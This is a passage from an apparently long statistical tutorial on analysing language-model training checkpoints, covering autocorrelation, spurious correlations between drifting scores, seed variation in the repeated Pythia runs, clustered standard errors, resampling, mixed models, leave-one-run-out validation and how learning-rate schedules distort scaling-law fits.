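| 0.5 | equally large | 5 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | twice as large | 5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.25 |

For a trend across model sizes with $r = 0.8$, using 154 checkpoints per model instead of one shrinks the standard error of the slope by a factor of only $\sqrt{154/123.4}$, or 1.12, compared with 12 if the checkpoints were independent.

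The same checkpoints can be much more informative about a different question, such as how flattery changes with training tokens within these five runs. The United Nations Statistics Division notes in a handbook chapter on surveys that a design effect applies to one estimate, and other estimates from the same survey have different design effects. Here, a run's own deviation shifts its whole curve up or down without changing the slope, so it doesn't affect the slope estimate. If all runs have checkpoints at the same token counts, the design effect for the slope is $1-r$, or 0.2, and the 100 checkpoints estimate the slope as precisely as 500 unrelated models would. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every run has the same true slope and that temporary deviations vanish before the next checkpoint. If slopes differ between runs, the precision of any claim beyond these five again depends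 on the number of runs.

The second assumption usually fails when checkpoints are close together. Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighboring points in a series to deviate from the trend in the same direction. In the simplest model of it, neighbors have correlation $p$, points two apart have $p^2$, points three apart $p^3$, and so on. For a long series of $n$ points, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent points by the factor

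$$1 + 2(p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+p}{1-p},$$

so the effective sample size is $n(1-p)/(1+p)$. With $p = 0.9$, again an illustrative value, Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints are worth about 8 independent observations.

Saving checkpoints more often would not help. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, the series would have 286 points, but neighboring points would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95, and the formula would give the same effective sample size. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, made the same observation about smooth economic series, where each new value is so close to the last that it adds very little information. A longer run would help if its deviations faded as quickly. At $p = 0.9$, a deviation halves in about seven checkpoints. At $p = 0.99$, it takes about 69, roughly half the Pythia run, and the formula breaks down,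 giving an effective sample size below one.

The two formulas deal with different parts of the score. The 8 observations are 8 looks at the passing deviation of one run, and that run's own deviation is the same in all of them. For the mean of one run, ignoring test-sampling error, the variance is

$$\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2\,\frac{1+p}{n(1-p)}.$$

Adding checkpoints shrinks only the second term, which comes from the passing deviations. If the two kinds of deviation are equally large, five Pythia-length runs with $p = 0.9$ are equivalent to about 9 independent observations in total, compared with almost 10 if the passing deviations were independent. Autocorrelation has little effect here because the runs' own deviations already dominate. It matters far more when a researcher compares two scores from a single run.

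### Why two drifting scores correlate

Researchers with long checkpoint series often ask whether two behaviors are related. If flattery and social bias both rise during training, their correlation across 143 checkpoints will be high, and it will be highly significant on a standard test.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, illustrated this problem by comparing the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over those 46 years, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary formula, chance correlations in 46 observations have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{46}$, about 0.15, so a correlation this high should arise by chance less than once in many millions of cases.

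The formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, and neither series came close to meeting that assumption. To show how much this matters, Yule took two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is exactly zero. Over a much shorter stretch, both are nearly straight lines, and their correlation is close to $+1$ or $-1$ almost wherever the stretch begins, so the most common results are the furthest from the full-cycle value of zero. A training run is also one short stretch, in which most scores mainly rise or mainly fall.

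A trend isn't even necessary. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, in which every value is the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. In series of 50 points, a standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship about three quarters of the time. The usual threshold for the test statistic is about 2, and they estimated that the correct one was 11.2. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test found a relationship 96% of the time. (A general mathematical proof took until Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, who derived how widely the correlation between two independent random walks varies.)

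When deviations do fade, the problem is smaller and one can calculate it. Granger and Newbold quote a formula of Maurice Kendall's for two unrelated series with autocorrelations $p_1$ and $p_2$, in which the variance of their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+p_1p_2}{1-p_1p_2}.$$

With 143 checkpoints and both autocorrelations at 0.9, the estimated correlation has the same variance as one from about 15 independent pairs. A correlation of 0.4 is then about 1.5 standard errors from zero, rather than the nearly 5 given by the ordinary formula. This assumes that the trend has been correctly removed from the scores, and the problem is much worse with raw scores.

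In economics, an apparent relationship between variables can disappear when the trend is removed. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on the money supply and on government and other autonomous spending, which explained 99% of the variation in yearly levels but none of the variation in year-to-year changes. Working with changes instead of levels is one of several remedies, but they warn that it doesn't work in every case.

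Yule thought the correlation between marriages and deaths was a fluke that would vanish over a much longer period. A correlation between two scores that rise during training is harder to recognize as misleading, because training drives both scores and they would probably rise again if someone repeated the run. Ten new seeds could produce ten correlations of 0.95. These would show that both behaviors reliably develop during training, but not whether one influences the other or whether they share a mechanism. Vocabulary and knowledge of geography, for example, also both improve during training. Better evidence would be that runs with unusually high flattery for their stage of training also had unusually high bias.

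Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the internal states of models at many checkpoints of the repeated Pythia runs. They then correlated the resulting curves between model sizes. The average correlations for three measures were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, all with $p$-values below 0.001, and they concluded that smaller models are strongly indicative of larger ones in this respect. That may well be true, since the measures began to change at around step 1,000 in every size. But the classifiers' accuracy rises early and then mostly levels off, and any two curves of that shape are highly correlated. If the $p$-values come from the standard test, which treats the dozens of checkpoints as independent, they add no evidence.

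### What repeated runs of Pythia show

The correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 above are only examples. Measuring a run's own deviation requires training the same model several times, and few groups have done this for language models and published the checkpoints. The Pythia repeats, with ten seeds for each of five sizes, are the largest public set. A new seed changes the starting weights and how the training program packs documents into sequences, but not the text collection or the recipe. The spread between these seeds therefore leaves out two of the differences between developers' models.

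Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to individual questions with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, $P_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because models at this stage tend to choose the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training, while each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising. Some of that rise is built into the measure, since the last checkpoint necessarily agrees with itself. But if the runs had been converging on the same answers, agreement between seeds should have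 risen too. Instead, each run settled on its own answers. Two late checkpoints from the same run therefore resemble each other far more than either resembles a checkpoint from another seed, which is how a run-level deviation appears in answers to individual questions.

The effect on average scores was much smaller. Accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of each size, because two models can fail on different questions and still get the same total. So a kappa of 0.5 does not by itself mean that $r$ is high for accuracy. That level of agreement matters more for measures that depend on a few specific prompts, such as whether a model endorses a particular conspiracy theory. On such a measure, 154 checkpoints from one run may all share the same idiosyncrasy. Scores on gender-bias tests did vary widely across seeds, though van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests.

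Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for seeds whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size, and found two among the 50 runs. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the largest size tested, and their loss had suddenly spiked during training (seeds 3 and 4). Someone who had trained only one model of that size could easily have got one of these two, and all its later checkpoints would have been affected.

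These two runs also show that deviations don't always divide neatly into constant and passing ones. Their accuracy was ordinary at first, then dropped suddenly. Statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, began to differ from those of the other seeds long before the accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to sort each run's checkpoints into five stages. The two bad runs entered one of the stages too early and never made the usual transition to the next. This method was of limited use as an early warning, because reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

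There is much less evidence about how the behavior of large models depends on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten repeated runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by another group, but the checkpoints are not public. Training a frontier model ten times to measure this would be too expensive.

### Can late fluctuations stand in for repeated runs?

If the fluctuations within one run revealed how much whole runs differ, nobody would need the repeats. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, seem at first sight to have found such a shortcut. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in the order of their data, and tested about 3,200 checkpoints. They then compared several kinds of noise:

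- checkpoint noise, the standard deviation of the scores at a run's last checkpoints, divided by their mean
- seed noise, the spread between runs with different starting weights, after averaging each run's last 20 checkpoints
- data-order noise, measured in the same way for runs with different data orders

Checkpoint noise correlated strongly with seed noise ($R^2 = 0.82$) and data-order noise ($R^2 = 0.86$). Checkpoint noise served as the general measure of noise because measuring it required no additional training runs.

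These are correlations across benchmarks, with each benchmark as one data point. Benchmarks with noisy scores from checkpoint to checkpoint also have noisy scores from run to run, which is useful for choosing a benchmark, the purpose of the study. But the two kinds of noise may still differ in size. $R^2$ would be 1 if seed noise were exactly half of checkpoint noise on every benchmark, and also if it were exactly double. For five runs, half gives an $r$ of 0.2 and at most 25 effective observations, while double gives an $r$ of 0.8 and at most 6.25.

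The strong correlations may also be partly due to how the noise is calculated. Every measure is relative to the average score, so all of them are large on a test where models get almost nothing right. Over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, saved 1,000 steps apart, checkpoint noise ranged from 0.4% of the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 54% on a set of 500 competition math problems. With a range that wide, two kinds of noise can correlate closely across benchmarks and still differ by a factor of two or three on any one of them.

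Heineman and colleagues list the sizes of checkpoint noise but only plot those of seed and data-order noise. In OLMo 2, checkpoint noise mostly falls as models get larger:

| Benchmark | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
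| GSM8K (school math problems) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

These figures may slightly overestimate or underestimate the passing deviation. Any remaining upward trend in the last 30,000 steps inflates them. Autocorrelation lowers them, because the scores of neighboring checkpoints that deviate in the same direction differ less than independent scores would. Heineman and colleagues assumed that the scores were independent when they calculated how many checkpoints are enough to measure the noise.

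The study clearly shows that fluctuations between checkpoints are separate from test-sampling error. A set of about 30,000 automatically generated questions had more checkpoint noise than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, and BoolQ had little test-sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise. Since the questions were the same at every checkpoint, the models' answers must have been changing. Writing more prompts for a sycophancy test therefore won't necessarily make its curve smoother. Changing how the test is scored often helps more. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, measured per byte of text, the spread between models became much larger relative to the noise on most tests.

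The study also found that averaging extra checkpoints from one run is useful. Heineman and colleagues replaced each model's final score with the mean score of its last five checkpoints and repeated the DataDecide exercise of ranking text collections with small models. For the average over 30 benchmarks, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 68.9% to 71.3% with the probability-based score, and from 62% to 77% with ordinary scores such as accuracy. Results for single benchmarks were less impressive. HellaSwag improved from 92.4% to 94.0%, several tests did not change, and a few, including the social-reasoning test SocialIQA, became slightly worse.

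Averaging also helped with scaling laws. Heineman and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model. Using averages for the smaller models reduced the prediction error on 20 of 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

Averaging a run's checkpoints treats them as repeated measurements of one model, so it adds no data points to the fit. It can reduce only temporary deviations and the part of the test-sampling error that changes between checkpoints. If the correlation between checkpoints is $r = 0.8$, averaging any number of them lowers the variance of a run's score by at most 20%, and reducing the rest requires more runs.

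## Analyzing checkpoint data with the run as the unit

A table of checkpoint scores usually has one row per checkpoint, with columns for the run, the model's size, the number of training tokens and the score. Statistics software treats 100 rows from five runs as 100 independent observations unless the analyst specifies which rows come from the same run. Several standard methods account for this grouping. They differ in how much they assume, and most become unreliable with only five or six runs, which is about as many as language model researchers usually have.

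### One summary per run

The simplest method is to reduce each run to one number and fit the trend to those numbers. For a claim about finished models, the number could be the average score of the last 20 checkpoints. For a claim about change during training, it could be the slope of the score against the logarithm of training tokens. Each run then contributes one data point, so correlation between checkpoints of the same run can't distort the standard error.

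Economists have the same problem with students from one school or workers from one state, and call such groups clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a method by Ibragimov and Müller that estimates an effect separately in each cluster and then applies a t-test to the estimates. Treating each run as a cluster, researchers can use this method to estimate the effect of more training, but not the effect of model size, because size doesn't change within a run.

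The summaries also have to be comparable across runs. The last 20 public checkpoints cover 14% of a Pythia run but only about 1% of the main training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, so it is safer to average over the same fraction of each run. An average discards the shape of the curve, so a score that rose and then fell can have the same average as one that never changed.

### A forecast from five generations

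Suppose a company has released five generations of a model, and someone wants to predict how often the sixth will flatter its users. The generations have positions 1 to 5, and the true trend is a straight line. Each run deviates from the line with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (a variance of 16). Late checkpoints scatter independently around their run's level with a variance of 4. The average of $m$ late checkpoints from run $i$, $\bar y_i$, then deviates from the line with variance $16 + 4/m$.

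A least-squares line through the five averages, extended to position 6, gives run $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x_i-3)(6-3)}{10},$$

where 3 is the mean position and 10 is the sum of squared distances from it. The forecast is therefore

$$\hat f(6) = -0.4\,\bar y_1 - 0.1\,\bar y_2 + 0.2\,\bar y_3 + 0.5\,\bar y_4 + 0.8\,\bar y_5 .$$

The squares of these weights add up to 1.1, so the fitted line at position 6 has variance $1.1\,(16+4/m)$. The sixth model will also deviate from the line, with variance 16, so the variance of the forecast error for its level is

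$$1.1\left(16+\frac{4}{m}\right) + 16 .$$

With one checkpoint per run, the variance is $22 + 16 = 38$, a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. With 20 checkpoints per run, it is $17.8 + 16 = 33.8$, a standard deviation of about 5.8. Collecting twenty times as many scores reduces the standard deviation by only 6%, and an unlimited number of checkpoints would still leave it at about 5.8.

An analyst who treats all 100 scores as independent gets a very different error for the line. Each score has a total variance of $16 + 4 = 20$, and the sum of squared distances is now $20 \times 10 = 200$, so the calculation gives

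$$20\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{(6-3)^2}{200}\right) = 1.1 ,$$

or a standard error of about 1.05 points. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{17.8}$, about 4.2. A supposed 95% interval based on the smaller figure extends 2.1 points to either side and would contain the true value of the trend only 38% of the time.

Real forecasts are even less certain because the analyst has to estimate the variances. With five summaries, a 95% interval for the sixth model's level extends 3.2 standard deviations, or about 18.5 points, to either side. That may be too wide to be useful, but it reflects how uncertain a forecast from five models is.

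If neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 instead of scattering independently, 20 checkpoints per run lower the forecast's standard deviation only to 6.0.

### Standard errors clustered by run

Clustered standard errors let the analyst keep every checkpoint in the fit. The program first fits an ordinary least-squares line to all the scores. It then calculates the error of the slope from the residuals $\hat e_{ij}$, adding them up within each run before squaring:

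$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sum_i \left(\sum_j (x_i-\bar x)\,\hat e_{ij}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_{i,j} (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}.$$

If a run's residuals are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and their sum stays small. If they are all positive, their sum is large, which makes the standard error large too. The method allows any pattern of correlation within a run, including autocorrelation, as long as different runs are independent.

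Having only five runs is a problem because the numerator then adds up only five squares. The fitted line is also pulled towards the runs it is fitted to, especially those at the ends, which makes the residuals smaller than the true deviations. In the five-generation example, the usual version of the formula, which includes a small-sample correction, gives on average only 61% of the correct variance at position 6, or a standard error of about 3.3 points instead of 4.2. This happens even though the runs are equally variable and have the same number of checkpoints.

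A different version, the cluster jackknife, leaves out one run at a time, refits the line, and calculates the variance from how much the estimate changes:

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\hat\beta^{(i)}-\hat\beta\right)^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the number of runs and $\hat\beta^{(i)}$ is the estimate without run $i$. In the same example, it gives a standard error of about 5.6, which is too large but errs on the safe side. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), a simulation study of methods for measuring policy effects, found that jackknife errors were always much better than the alternatives it tested. They still produced too many false positives when the policy applied to only a few clusters.

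It is unclear how many clusters are enough. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the common rule of thumb that 50 suffice. They write that the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases, but can fail with 200 or more in unfavorable ones. Five or six runs are fewer than even the 20 that can work in very favorable cases. MacKinnon (2025) adds in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that analysts cannot know when they have enough clusters, because other features of the data also matter.

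Two of the unfavorable cases are easy to create with checkpoints. One is a dataset in which a single run has most of the rows. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations with 201 clusters, one of which had half the observations, where tests at the 5% level gave false positives almost 50% of the time. Combining the 1,540 checkpoints of the ten Pythia models with the roughly 1,400 of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model would produce a dataset much like this. Using the same number of checkpoints from every run avoids the problem.

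The other is a comparison in which only one run received some treatment, such as filtered training data. The fit matches that run's average exactly, so the run's residuals add up to zero and the run contributes nothing to the estimated error. The resulting standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

For a claim about language models in general, clustering by suite is more appropriate than clustering by run, although it leaves even fewer clusters. Deviations from the trend may also be correlated across Pythia models at the same training step, since the models have all just processed the same text. Two-way clustering can allow for correlation within both runs and steps, but it needs many clusters of each kind.

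### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on artificial datasets drawn from the real one. For checkpoint data, the program should draw whole runs, because drawing individual checkpoints would wrongly treat them as independent. With five runs, it draws five times with replacement, keeps all the checkpoints of each run it draws, and refits the trend. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the fitted trends serves as the standard error.

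This method works for almost any kind of fit, including a scaling law with five parameters, but it needs many runs. Five runs can form only 126 different collections. About a third of the draws omit the newest generation, which has the greatest weight in the forecast above. Nearly 10% of the draws contain no more than two different runs, so a straight line either passes exactly through both or cannot be fitted. MacKinnon and colleagues can't recommend the method without reservation for nonlinear models, because little is known about how it performs in small samples.

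For linear trends, they recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. It keeps every run in place and tests a specific hypothesis, such as a slope of zero. The program fits the data under that hypothesis, then creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of the residuals. One coin toss per run decides whether all of its residuals change sign, which preserves the correlation between them. The $p$-value is the share of artificial datasets with a trend at least as strong as the real one.

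With five runs, there are only $2^5 = 32$ ways to choose the signs. One reproduces the actual data, and flipping all of its signs gives an equally strong slope in the opposite direction. If both count, the $p$-value can never fall below $2/32$, or 6.25%, so even a perfect trend would not be significant at the 5% level. Six runs lower the minimum to 3.1%. A variant with six possible multipliers instead of two gives 7,776 combinations for five runs, which largely removes this limit. But five runs are still few, and the wild bootstrap tends to become less accurate with fewer runs.

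### A level and a slope for each run

A mixed model describes the dependence between checkpoints explicitly. For a score $y_{ij}$ of run $i$ at checkpoint $j$, a suitable version is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 t_{ij} + a_i + b_i t_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the run's generation or the logarithm of its model size, and $t_{ij}$ measures training progress. The three $\beta$ terms describe the trend shared by all runs. Each run also has its own deviation in level, $a_i$, and in slope, $b_i$, both assumed to be random draws from normal distributions. The correlation between the residuals $e_{ij}$ at checkpoints $j$ and $k$ decreases with the distance between them, for example as $p^{|j-k|}$. If $t_{ij}$ is zero at the end of training, $a_i$ is the finished model's deviation from the shared trend, which is usually the quantity of interest.

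The program estimates the trend, the variances and the autocorrelation together. A run with three checkpoints has a less certain level than one with 300, so the model gives it less weight. The model also separates the effect of more training from the effect of a later generation. With equal numbers of checkpoints and no autocorrelation, it gives the same line for the five generations as a fit to their averages, so it does not improve that forecast.

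Estimating a separate, unrestricted level for every run works for the effect of training, but it makes the effect of size impossible to estimate, because the separate levels can account for any difference between a small model and a large one. Treating the levels as random draws avoids this problem by assuming that they scatter around a common trend.

The weak point is the variance between runs, which has to be estimated from five runs. If the estimated standard deviation is 4 points, with three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 2.3 to 14.9 points. Forecast intervals that use the estimate of 4 without accounting for this uncertainty will be too narrow. If the estimate is zero, the fitted model includes no run-specific deviations.

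The program can also assign variation to the wrong part of the model. A temporary deviation that takes half the run to fade looks much like a permanent one, and more checkpoints from the same period don't help to distinguish them. Real deviations also don't have to follow the assumed pattern. MacKinnon and colleagues call the simplest version, in which each cluster has only a shift in level, "almost certainly too simple", and they expect more elaborate versions to give fragile results. A mixed model is probably most useful for describing how runs differ in shape, and the fit to one summary per run can serve as a check on any conclusions about size drawn from it.

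### Leaving out a whole run

Validation tests a fit on held-out data. Analysts usually hold out rows at random, but with checkpoints this leaks information. A checkpoint from step 50,000 may be in the test set while its neighbors from steps 49,000 and 51,000 are in the fitting set. All three share the run's own deviation and probably much of its passing deviation, so the fitting data already contain most of the information needed to predict the test checkpoint's result.

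In the five-generation example, predicting a randomly omitted checkpoint from a straight line fitted to the rest gives a typical error of about 3.7 points. Fitting a separate level for every run reduces this to about 2.1. Random splits would therefore favor the fit with separate levels, even though it can't forecast a new run because it has no estimated level for one. They also understate the straight line's forecasting error, which is typically about 6.1 points for a checkpoint of the sixth generation.

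The same leak occurs with other kinds of data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that segments of brain recordings from one person can end up on both sides of the split. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) describes the same problem with segments of radio recordings used to identify drones.

The remedy is to leave out all the checkpoints of one run, fit the trend to the other runs, predict the omitted run, and repeat this for every run. Any choice the analyst bases on the data, such as how many early checkpoints to drop or which form of curve to fit, has to be made again each time without the omitted run. Otherwise the omitted run still influences its own prediction.

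Some omitted runs test a forecast better than others. When the third of five generations is omitted, the line fills a gap between known models, and the typical error for a checkpoint is 4.9 points. The error is 6.7 points when the first or fifth is omitted and the line has to extend beyond the known models. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the flight of small drones, draws a similar distinction for data with a time order. Random splits can be appropriate for filling gaps, but many forecasting tasks need tests that predict later data from earlier data. Here, that would mean predicting the fifth generation from the first four, and perhaps the fourth from the first three.

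This leaves only one or two relevant errors, and even the full procedure gives five. One unusual run can dominate the average. Leave-one-run-out validation measures the right thing, but with five runs its estimate is very imprecise. It also can't reliably identify a bad run, as Choshen and colleagues found when they tried it on scaling laws.

### More checkpoints or another run

Extra checkpoints make the estimate of a run's own level more precise. In the example, averaging 20 of them reduces the error due to temporary fluctuations from 2 points to about 0.45, or to 1.5 if neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9. They also help measure how large those fluctuations are. Heineman and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model and compared their scatter with that of all 30. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate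 on almost every benchmark. Getting within 20% of the full set's scatter usually took about 20, which is probably an underestimate because those 20 made up two thirds of the full set.

Only a run's checkpoints show whether a behavior appeared suddenly, rose steadily, or peaked halfway through training and then declined. Smoothing scores across checkpoints also makes comparisons during training more reliable. When Heineman and colleagues ranked partly trained models, a moving average of each model's scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint at almost every stage.

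Checkpoints also reveal spikes and other outliers. If the last checkpoint is 8 points above the checkpoints just before it, it is probably a poor measure of the run's level, but someone who tested only that checkpoint couldn't tell. A sudden, lasting change in the middle of a run can mean that training went wrong, as it did in two of the repeated Pythia runs. Analysts should decide what counts as an outlier before fitting the trend, and report the fit with and without the affected run. If failed runs are common, a trend that excludes them describes only successful training.

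Another run, though, improves the forecast more than any number of checkpoints. The table below compares several ways of adding data to the five generations. A second seed helps more when more of a run's deviation comes from its seed than from its recipe (its data, architecture and training methods), because a new seed changes only the seed's part.

| Data | Scores | Forecast SD if the seed causes all of the run's deviation | Forecast SD if the seed causes a quarter of its variance |
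|---|---|---|---|
| Five generations, 1 checkpoint each | 5 | 6.16 | 6.16 |
| Five generations, 20 checkpoints each | 100 | 5.82 | 5.82 |
| One earlier generation added, 1 checkpoint each | 6 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Second seed of the newest generation added, 1 checkpoint each | 6 | 5.48 | 6.00 |
| Two seeds of every generation, 1 checkpoint each | 10 | 5.20 | 5.80 |

Adding one earlier generation, with a single score, helps slightly more than adding 95 checkpoints. A second seed of the newest generation helps more than either if the seed causes all the deviation, but less if the recipe causes most of it. Successive generations from one company usually differ in recipe, so the last column is probably more realistic for them. Within a suite that shares one recipe, the seed should account for more of the deviation. Even then, Choshen and colleagues suggest training more sizes rather than repeating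 the same ones, since each new size also has a new seed. No design can bring the standard deviation below 4 points, because the sixth model will have its own deviation.

The table leaves out another use of repeated seeds, which is to help explain why a point falls off the trend line. With one run per generation, a point above the line could mean that the run was unusual or that the true trend is curved. Several runs of the same generation with different seeds can distinguish these explanations, at least for the part of the deviation that comes from the seed.

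Using existing checkpoints saves compute because someone else has already done the training, but testing them still takes compute. Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 GPU hours to train their 20 repeated models with 1 billion parameters, and 94,000 to run all the evaluations in the study. For small models and a long list of tests, training a few new models and testing a few checkpoints from each may take less compute than testing every checkpoint from the old runs.

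## How the learning-rate schedule can create a false trend

Grouping checkpoints by run corrects the error bars, but it can't correct a distortion that all the runs share. In the Pythia suite, for example, the learning rate is high early in every run and low at the end. If a high learning rate raises some score, early checkpoints will score too high at every size and seed, and the score will seem to fall with training. Extra seeds would show the same fall. Leaving out one run at a time wouldn't expose the problem either, because the omitted run has the same schedule as the runs used to predict it.

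### Why a mid-run checkpoint differs from a finished model

A mid-run checkpoint usually has a higher loss than a finished model with the same $N$ and $D$, because its learning rate has not finished falling. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine down to a tenth of its peak, so halfway through its 300-billion-token run, the rate is still 55% of the peak. In a run planned for 150 billion tokens, the rate would already have fallen to 10% by that point.

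A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose its loss is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$, and each gradient contains random noise $\xi_t$ with variance $s^2$, because a batch is only a small sample of text. The update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(h w_t + \xi_t).$$

The weight never comes to rest at zero. It keeps fluctuating around it, and the average loss stays above the minimum by

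$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

when the learning rate is small. Halving the rate eventually halves this excess. But a low rate throughout would be a poor choice, because the weight would take much longer to get near zero in the first place. Real models have billions of weights and a far more complicated loss, but a similar trade-off applies. According to *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), changing the schedule can alter both the progress of training and the build-up of random error.

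*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Chinchilla law, measured how much a mismatched schedule harms the final model. It fixed the number of training steps and compared cosine schedules planned for 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times that number. The final model was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) found that a matched cosine also gives a better theoretical bound for much simpler optimization problems, so the effect is probably not limited to language models.

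Hoffmann and colleagues' main experiments also show the effect. They trained each model size with four schedules, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest, and identified the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. At every budget, that run was in the last 15% of its schedule.

A mid-run checkpoint distorts a trend when the gap between its loss and that of a finished model trained on the same number of tokens changes along the run. In a run with a full decay, the gap must change because it is zero at the final checkpoint. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 2.414 for a run of 75 billion tokens and 2.295 for one of 300 billion, a fall of 0.119. Suppose a researcher has only the 300-billion-token run, and the high learning rate at 75 billion tokens makes that checkpoint's loss 0.05 higher than a finished model's.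 The loss then appears to fall by 0.169, 42% too much. If the other constants are known, fitting the law to these losses gives an exponent $\beta$ of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The fitted law then overestimates the improvement from 300 billion to 1.2 trillion tokens by about a quarter.

If the checkpoints all come from a long phase with a constant learning rate, the gap between their loss and the loss after decay may be nearly the same for all of them. The fit then mostly absorbs this gap into the constant term $E$, and the slope is less distorted. Even so, the loss of finished models may fall at a different rate. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) analyzes a solvable mathematical model in which the best schedule makes the loss fall with a better exponent than any constant rate does, so the gap is not a fixed amount.

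The gap may also depend on model size. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) compared three schedule shapes in a smaller and a larger model at 3, 10 and 100 billion tokens. The differences in loss between the shapes shrank with more data, but more slowly in the larger model. These were finished runs, so the result doesn't directly measure the gap at mid-run checkpoints, but it suggests that comparing model sizes at the same training step won't always cancel out a schedule's effects.

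Adding the learning rate to the regression doesn't solve the problem within a single run. In a cosine run, the token count determines the learning rate exactly, and after warm-up the learning rate falls as the token count rises, so the data include no case where only one of them changes. Any estimate of their separate effects therefore depends on the curve shape the researcher assumed for each, and adding more checkpoints from the same run doesn't change that.

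Researchers know the usual direction of the error for loss, but often not for other scores. For example, a model with strongly fluctuating weights might flatter its users more than one whose weights have settled, or less, or by the same amount. Learning-rate decay could therefore create a false rise or fall in flattery, or hide a real change.

### The dispute over compute-optimal training

The most famous argument about schedules concerned how to divide a fixed amount of training compute $C$ between a larger model and more text. If the best model size grows as $C^a$, the best number of tokens grows roughly as $C^{1-a}$. A small error in $a$ therefore becomes a large error in the recommended model size when the trend is extrapolated to much larger $C$.

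Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put $a$ at 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They based this on whole learning curves, so many of their data points were, in effect, intermediate checkpoints. Nearly all runs used the same schedule, a 3,000-step warm-up followed by a cosine decay that reached zero at 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. The paper reports that the schedule made little difference to results at convergence. But it recommends stopping well before convergence, when the learning rate in these runs was still high.

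Hoffmann and colleagues reached a very different answer two years later. They trained over 400 models with matched schedules and estimated $a$ in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implies that model size and data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on a quarter of the data, but did better on a large range of tests.

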